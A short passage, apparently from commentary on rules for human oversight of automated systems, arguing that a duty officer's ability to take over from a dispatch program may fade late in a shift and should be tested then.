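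Neither article sets a maximum takeover time or requires a test of readiness late in a shift. A well-trained ambulance duty officer with full authority to override the program might still be unable to take over after five hours of watching it. The ambulance service would need to test her at that point in a shift to know whether her oversight would be effective.
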